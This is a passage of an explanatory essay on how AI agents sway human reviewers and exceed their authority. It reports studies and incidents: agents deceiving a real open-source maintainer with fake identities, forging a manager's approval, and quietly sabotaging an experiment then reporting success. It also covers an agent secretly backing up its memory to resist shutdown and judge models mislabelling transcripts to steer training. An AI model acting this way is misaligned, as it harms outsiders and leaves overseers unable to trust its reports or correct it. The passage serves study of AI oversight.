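The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been chance. Each participant made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions, so the trial had much less data to detect it. The agent may not have needed to argue for a recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. That result needs repeating because the analysis was exploratory and there were so few recommendations, but the mechanism is easy to follow. The choice of measure, method, farms and weights determines the estimate, which largely determines whether the service clears the board's threshold.

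Afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The others may still have been aware of its influence, since someone asked to justify a statistical method would normally give reasons for the method without saying who suggested it. To an auditor, the written rationale still reads like independent judgement, whether or not any took place. Turner draws the related conclusion that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

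Neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. All of them knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so they were less equipped to judge the agent's suggestions than they would have been in their own field. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This weakens the usual safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the data, although an effect of 72 points is too large for such choices to explain much of it.

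### Influence without error

Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes there is a correct answer, because it defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. The 86% is therefore not a rate of commission errors, and it should not be compared with the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's flight simulator. The closest outcome to an error was a recommendation that conflicted with the participant's own estimate, and the trial did not establish that the agent's lean made this more common.

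The agent influenced the analysts by "making the case for only one option", in the authors' words, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. By that test the agent persuaded the analysts, because it did not deceive anyone. They were free to inspect its reasons but often did not.

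The agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms might sensibly accept an honest suggestion from a tool that prevents so many errors.

Relying on an agent's advice makes reviewers' judgements less independent. A second opinion is valuable because it is formed separately and might differ from the first. An agent with no assigned lean made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so real agents have consistent preferences even when nobody gives them any. Suppose that 100 analysts would split evenly on a decision on their own, and that all of them use an agent that favours the same option. At the trial's rate, 86 would choose that option. Their reports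 would appear to show a strong consensus, but much of it would be one system's preference repeated. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety, where the preference would come from the kind of system under review. Checking the reports only for errors would not reveal the false consensus, because they contain no errors.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. In it, 233 people considered everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden objective of promoting a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by as much as 38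 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of the people they advised still called them helpful. Adding established manipulation tactics did not reliably increase these shifts.

The participants made hypothetical choices and had no professional duty to check the advice, so the figures do not carry over to an engineer reviewing code. But the results do show that people's willingness to be led, which looked harmless in the Anthropic trial, can produce worse choices when the adviser's aim is bad, and that people are almost as satisfied with the advice when this happens.

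### When the system explains itself

Reviewers reasonably treat an explanation as evidence. A human colleague who has misunderstood a problem often struggles to explain the solution, so a clear account is a sign that the work is sound. How strong a sign depends on how often the same source would give an equally convincing account of a wrong answer:

odds after the explanation = odds before × P(convincing, if right) ÷ P(convincing, if wrong)

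If a system is right 75% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 3 to 1. If it explains 95% of its right answers convincingly but only 30% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises those odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. If it explains 90% of its wrong answers convincingly, the odds rise only to about 3.2 to 1, or 76%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the explanation. These figures are invented, but a system trained to write well is likely to be closer to the second case. Its explanation also draws on the same information and misunderstandings as its answer, so agreement between the two is only weak confirmation that the answer is right.

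People often mistake fluency, the ease with which a text reads, for accuracy. The closest direct evidence is more about how much an AI system writes than how polished its writing is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change others' minds on policy questions, then fact-checked the conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The AI systems achieved this by making more claims, while using fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

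Skilled reviewers can resist an AI's influence by checking its work closely. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and finished less as a result. This is consistent with the Anthropic trial, where experience made no clear difference, because reviewers there chose between two defensible options and had no fault to find.

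An explanation also directs the reviewer's attention. If a summary discusses three code files at length and gives the settings file half a sentence, the developer is likely to focus on the code files. This is one reason hazard analysts treat review anchored on a system's own rationale as a hazard. Even reviewers who go beyond the explanation and check the answer against outside sources can end up more confident in a wrong answer.

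### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested one simple method on 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each freelancer received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Few of the freelancers could have answered the questions without help.

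For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions for each item, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

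The research questions did not help. Participants who had them answered 73% of items correctly, against 74% for those who did not (p = 0.19). The two other planned comparisons, based on the probability participants gave to the correct answer, also showed no significant difference. The sample gave a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four items in 48, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible. The group with the research questions did slightly worse in the first of two waves of participants, but not in the second.

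GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants in both groups would have scored as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

On average, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose again after they looked for evidence, even when the answer was wrong, although it rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Another had not understood the question and leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

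Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so a rise in confidence is not always a mistake. The average is more revealing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and that a participant begins 75% confident. Finding no contradiction should raise that to about 80%, and finding one should lower it to about 33%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should therefore be

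0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33% ≈ 66%

Average confidence in wrong answers is then lower than it was at the start, even though confidence rises in most individual cases. This is true whatever the figures, provided that the participant weighs the evidence correctly. A rise in average confidence on wrong answers therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or too little to what they found. The rise doesn't prove this, because GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions and the online material about those may have been unusually misleading. Participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first.

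The research questions had the problem of self-explanation. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A participant who worked through the list diligently could spend most of the 20 minutes on research that would not expose the error.

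Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the part that tested factual knowledge, participants did best when they did not question the model at all, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the pattern is what one would expect if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy outperforms both the person and the model working alone, even if the person never catches a model error. Its benefit shrinks as models improve and there are fewer questions that only the person can answer.

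In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with an older model before answering. They scored 69% if they saw no prepared arguments and 73% if they saw the model argue for both answers, while the model alone scored 75%. The study tested only laypeople, two-option questions and simple methods, not more elaborate ones such as debates over several rounds. Recchia and colleagues say that little can be concluded from their null results about scalable oversight in general. Still, doing better than simply accepting the model's answer is a demanding standard. They know of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method met it with a leading model that was free to give its own best answer.

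### Open and covert persuasion

The freelancers were led by an answer that was not written to persuade them, but AI systems are also very good at deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

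Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI systems' advantage over human debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by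 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

These results are compatible, because a chatbot can be highly persuasive once someone discusses a topic with it, yet have little effect if the topic seldom arises or the person can move on. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

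The covert result is mildly reassuring for reviewers, because an agent's occasional remarks in favour of looser permissions might do little to change a developer's general opinion of them. But an approval request is more like the open conversation. The agent raises the subject and presents a case, and the developer has to make a decision. Reviewers therefore lack the protection voters have, which is the freedom not to have the conversation.

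### From political opinion to technical review

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with bad objectives could persuade the people who audit them, but they did not test this. Their figures are a poor estimate of what would happen in an audit, which differs from their study in several ways.

Technical claims can often be tested. A developer who doubts that a line of code works can run it, but no such test settles whether a tax is fair. Reviewers should therefore be harder to mislead than voters, as long as they run a check that could expose the fault. This advantage disappears for judgement calls like those in the Anthropic trial, and the political evidence probably applies best to those decisions.

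Prior commitment, however, should make reviewers easier to persuade. Many people have held their political views for years and share them with friends, but few developers feel strongly about a line in a settings file. In Hackenburg's experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for ended up supporting it. In the Anthropic trial, analysts abandoned their own side 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The two measures are too different for a strict comparison, but professional knowledge clearly did not stop the analysts from changing their minds.

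It also matters less at work that persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This limits political influence, because an election may be months away. But an approval at work takes effect immediately, and a developer who has second thoughts the following week cannot recall customer records that have already left the company.

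The persuaders in all these experiments were also instructed to persuade. An ordinary coding agent is not, so the results show what a system could do to a reviewer, not what it usually does. Requiring accuracy might limit even what it could do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could shift beliefs in either direction, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a conspiracy theory.

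That protection works when the bad conclusion needs false claims to support it. The agent in the Anthropic trial was instructed to be honest, and it still determined most of the decisions, because there was a truthful case for each option. Similarly, an agent could truthfully say that the line in the settings file lets the tests run without interruption, and leave out what else the line permits.

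## How AI systems come to act beyond their authority

If the developer approves the added line along with the repaired test, the agent can run commands that used to need a person's consent, even though nobody at the company meant to give it that power. An agent's authority can also grow in other ways, several of which require no misconduct by the agent.

### Four routes to greater authority

People sometimes grant an agent authority deliberately but fail to foresee how the agent will use it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access so they could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents used this access to target real people, which AISI had not anticipated.

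AI systems also accumulate authority through exceptions that nobody withdraws. A developer who lets one command run without approval, then another a week later, may never review the full list, and withdrawing old permissions may be nobody's job. Institutions also leave old permissions in place. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. Later models could do much more with that access, and AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough.

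An agent may also infer authority from an ambiguous instruction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes a simulated company in which a manager boarding a flight tells a security agent, "Ship what you think makes us harder to breach." The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, put new security procedures into operation without approval and recorded that the manager had approved them. The instruction arguably covered the procedures, but it could not have covered forging the manager's approval.

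Finally, an agent may exceed an explicit limit on its authority. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. To cheat on a cybersecurity test, models left an isolated test environment, gained internet access without authorisation and broke into another company's systems.

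Expiry dates for permissions help when people have given an AI system too much authority, and clearer instructions help when they have told it too little. Both help much less when an agent crosses a limit it has been given. Theorists had reasons to expect such agents long before anyone observed one.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open, help achieve many different goals. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. On this view, an agent can have reason to seek power even if it doesn't value power itself. For example, a coding agent assigned to repair tests has a reason to widen its permissions because permission prompts slow down its work. It would have the same reason if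 its job were to translate a manual.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can either stop now, which leads to one outcome, or continue to a point where it can choose among three others. If its goal assigns values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is the better choice for three goals in four. Being switched off is like stopping, because it rules out the other outcomes.

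Critics object to the assumption that goals are drawn at random, because developers train models towards particular behaviour, including accepting correction. Counting possible goals is therefore a poor guide to which ones training produces. The theorem also concerns agents that choose optimally, which no existing model does. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted random desires for the sake of argument and still found only part of the predicted pattern. Such agents would lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and keeping more choices for later, but he found no similar general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

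These criticisms are strong against any attempt to derive a probability from the theory. They do not refute the more modest claim that a limit on an agent's authority usually gets in the way of its task. If the agent respects the limit anyway, something in its goals or training must explain why.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people want may help restrain an AI system. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled an agent that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The agent receives the same payoff as the human but does not know for certain what that payoff is.

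Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0 either way.

| Agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect reviewer | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a reviewer who approves 97% of requests regardless | 0.97 × 1 | 0.97 |

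Suppose an AI agent can act, switch itself off, or defer to a perfect reviewer, who blocks the action whenever it would do harm and allows it otherwise. If U is the action's value, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The agent therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch alone.

A careless reviewer removes that reason. Someone who approves 97% of requests whatever they contain blocks good and bad actions at the same rate, and the agent does slightly better by not asking. Claude Code users approve the same share of permission prompts, though not necessarily at random, and a little discrimination makes a difference. If *g* is the chance that the reviewer approves a good action and *h* the chance that they approve a harmful one,

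value of deferring = 7*g* − 6*h*

If a reviewer approves 97% of good actions but stops only 13.6% of harmful ones, the rate Anthropic's paid testers achieved, deferring to that reviewer is worth about 1.6. This is slightly more than acting alone is worth, and a modest loss from waiting for an answer would cancel the difference.

The value of asking depends as much on the agent's confidence as on the reviewer's care. With a perfect reviewer, asking gains 6 if the agent puts the chance of harm at 30%, but only 0.2 if it puts the chance at 1%. An agent that is wrongly confident its action is harmless will therefore expect to gain almost nothing from asking. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) similarly shows that errors in an agent's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

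The basic model assumes that the human knows what is good for them, sees the action as it really is and decides without time or effort, and that the agent wants what the human wants. The last assumption matters most. An agent might instead gain 10 from finishing its task whether or not the result harms anyone. Acting alone is then worth 10 to it, deferring to the careless reviewer 9.7, and deferring to the perfect reviewer only 7. This agent never gains by asking, and if it has to ask, it does better with an inattentive reviewer. An agent whose goals oppose the human's has even less reason to ask, because the reviewer approves exactly the actions the agent least wants to take.

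### The UK incident of July 2026

In AISI's test, a real agent acted without asking first. The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It left internet access open and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. AISI stresses that the public does not get access to frontier models under these conditions.

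In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions were in one of its 35 runs.

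Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but its maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

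The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer had no part in the exercise and presumably had no long record of good work from these accounts to encourage trust. A developer who has approved several hundred sound changes from the same agent is less well placed to catch a harmful one.

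AISI's own oversight was slower. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI ended every run within an hour. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warning that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

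AISI offers several explanations. The agent was persistent, and deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI also had not specifically told the agents to keep off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. It writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The omission makes this look partly like a case of inferred authority. But assigning a training exercise cannot reasonably be understood as authorising an agent to deceive strangers, so the conduct fell outside the agent's effective mandate even though the prompt did not explicitly prohibit it.

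### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

The most charitable explanation is that the agent thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. During the run, it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In its first report, AISI called the evidence on this mixed, and it published a fuller analysis in October.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator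 generating the results of its actions, or stopped to ask it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparation for an attack as continuing. When they also added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out attacking, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

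Three in 25 is a result from a small sample, compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%. The instruction also appeared in a summary, whereas operators would normally put such a limit in the prompt. The replays started when the model was already well into its plan. Still, this example of an agent acting against an explicit limit is as clear as any in the investigation, and it also shows that stating the limit plainly prevented most of the attacks.

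Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

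The reasons Mythos 5 gave were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. In about a third of its answers, it made the circular argument that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be a planted target. Every invalid justification they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real.

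Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion seems to depend on what would let the task continue. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain it, since Mythos 5 produced more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no inside information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

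In the off-switch game, such reasoning removes the uncertainty that makes asking worthwhile. If the agent concludes that nobody real can get hurt, it drops the −20 from its calculation. The reasoning also misleads anyone who reads it to check on the agent. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of several similar incidents because the model's written reasoning made the action look acceptable.

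### How widespread the behaviour is

To test whether the incident was a fluke, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning after earlier attempts had failed. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasoning of models that did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
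|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column affects how to interpret the zeros. Opus 5.5 held back mainly because its reasoning identified the attack as out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so a later model that finds it easy might not hold back. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low.

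UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that AISI was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute all of the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which they were.

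These rates were measured under pressure, in a setting that invites hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a sense of how rare severe cases are. It reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's tests, training environments and other internal sources. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, which had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access when it was actually online.

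Dividing four incidents by the total number of transcripts searched makes the behaviour look rarer than the evidence warrants. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and only 9.2 million reached the second stage of the search, in which Claude itself reviewed them. An earlier, narrower search missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Still, if agents routinely attacked outsiders whenever they were online, a search this large should have found more than four cases.

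### Agentic misalignment in simulated workplaces

Agents in cybersecurity tests are instructed to attack, so these tests cannot show whether agents exceed their authority in office work. Lynch and colleagues looked for such behaviour in a study published by Anthropic, which placed models from six developers in simulated workplaces where another AI system played the humans. In most scenarios they ran each model 20 times and had a separate model classify the results. They call it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own aim against its user's instructions.

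In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove certain internal representations from a model. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the role of the agent, wrote in its reasoning that openly cancelling the job would only lead the team to restart it. It instead quietly altered an input so that the run would finish normally but change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only after the lead asked specifically whether the run had used the approved material and whether the summary had left anything out.

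Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open defiance was much more common. Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work in 13 of its 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both told the team. Disclosure matters a great deal to a reviewer because a disclosed intervention can be disputed and reversed, although the agent is still overruling the people it works for.

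An AI agent can exceed its authority even when its motives are good. In a fraud scenario, a company founder asks an agent on his laptop to help with a payment to investors that conceals money he has taken for himself. Some models helped, and several falsified records in most of their runs. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent a misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud. It then passed private information to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have refused to help any further, because a model that is wrong about its user's guilt could do serious and irreversible damage.

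An agent can also exceed its authority by getting a person to act for it. When Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found signs that the company was overstating a safety result, it first complained internally, as it should have. Leadership told it to drop the matter. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Next, it gave a hesitant junior employee evidence, explained how she could take it outside the company and helped her word a post, while repeatedly telling her that she did not have to act. No single message amounted to an order, and the researchers could not build a reliable automatic test for the pattern. Direct leaks of confidential information were easier to count and were rare, with at most three in 20 runs for any model.

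The study's cleanest experiment tested AI judges, models that grade other models' behaviour. Researchers gave each judge transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When researchers instead said that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this training, its error rate fell to 17%. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3%.

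Because the transcripts were identical, the stated consequence must have caused the difference. A judge has authority to report what happened, but these judges used the label to influence training. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, largely because it began declining to answer, which the researchers regard as acceptable. Even with a formal option to decline, Claude judges gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of cases. Models from other developers were much less affected, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison is weak evidence of which developer's judges are more trustworthy.

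### Resistance to shutdown

Switching a system off is the last resort of human oversight, and instrumental convergence plainly predicts that AI systems will tend to resist it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere with it. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) examined an earlier version of that experiment and found that the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Much of the behaviour in that version therefore looks like models putting the task first when two instructions conflicted.

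One case in the summer 2026 study is harder to explain in this way, because no unfinished task competed with the agent's instructions. Lynch and colleagues gave a simulated agent broad permissions and told it to "comply gracefully" if the operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to preserve them. When told to remove the backup, it deleted the visible request but made a secret copy, and wrote in its reasoning that it would not disclose this. However, this is a single published transcript from a scenario designed to provoke such behaviour, and the study does not report how often it occurred.

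In earlier experiments by Anthropic, models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. The company has since reported substantial progress in training this behaviour away. But when researchers later suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The model's good conduct in that scenario evidently depended in part on recognising it as a test.

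None of this is evidence that deployed systems resist shutdown. In the UK incident, where agents deceived real people, AISI stopped every run without reported difficulty and found no attempt to break out of the test environment.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Sceptics can argue that nearly all of this evidence comes from staged situations, in which a model that has read many stories about rogue machines is given a villain, a deadline and an unguarded file, and continues the story. Lynch and colleagues concede part of this. They searched for failures, refined the scenarios against particular models and published the most striking transcripts, so their rates cannot be used to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that sabotaged most, also remarked most often that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of 20 runs. It acted covertly in seven of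 those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

A related objection is that a bad action does not prove a bad motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, describes a case in which researchers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model invented results instead. Closer inspection showed that the model had treated the planted text as a kind of attack it had learned in training to ignore, although its behavior had looked like deception in the company's interest.

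Researchers reply that a model can harm real people even when it believes it is in a fiction. Mythos 5 described its target, a real maintainer, as a character. Models also make this mistake in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A model may also behave better when it believes it is being tested, as the blackmail experiment showed.

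The reply refutes the claim that role-play makes the findings harmless, but the percentages still do not predict behavior in ordinary work. The UK incident happened with safeguards off, in an exercise that called for hacking and was sometimes set up so that the agent believed no legitimate solution existed. A developer whose agent is repairing a payment test cannot infer from Mythos 5's 60% how likely that agent is to deceive anyone. The findings do give the developer reason to think that an agent's sincere-sounding explanation of why an action is permitted may have been shaped by how much the task depended on that permission.

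## How training on human approval can reward misleading the reviewer

An agent's explanations also depend on which explanations people liked during its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers or choose the better of two, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce answers the reward model scores highly, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the need for such training with a large model that had not had it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with what read like a news item about President Bush signing an order. The same work suggests that the effects of RLHF are easiest to understand as changes of style, which a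 person can judge quickly. Judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer.

### A convincing wrong answer

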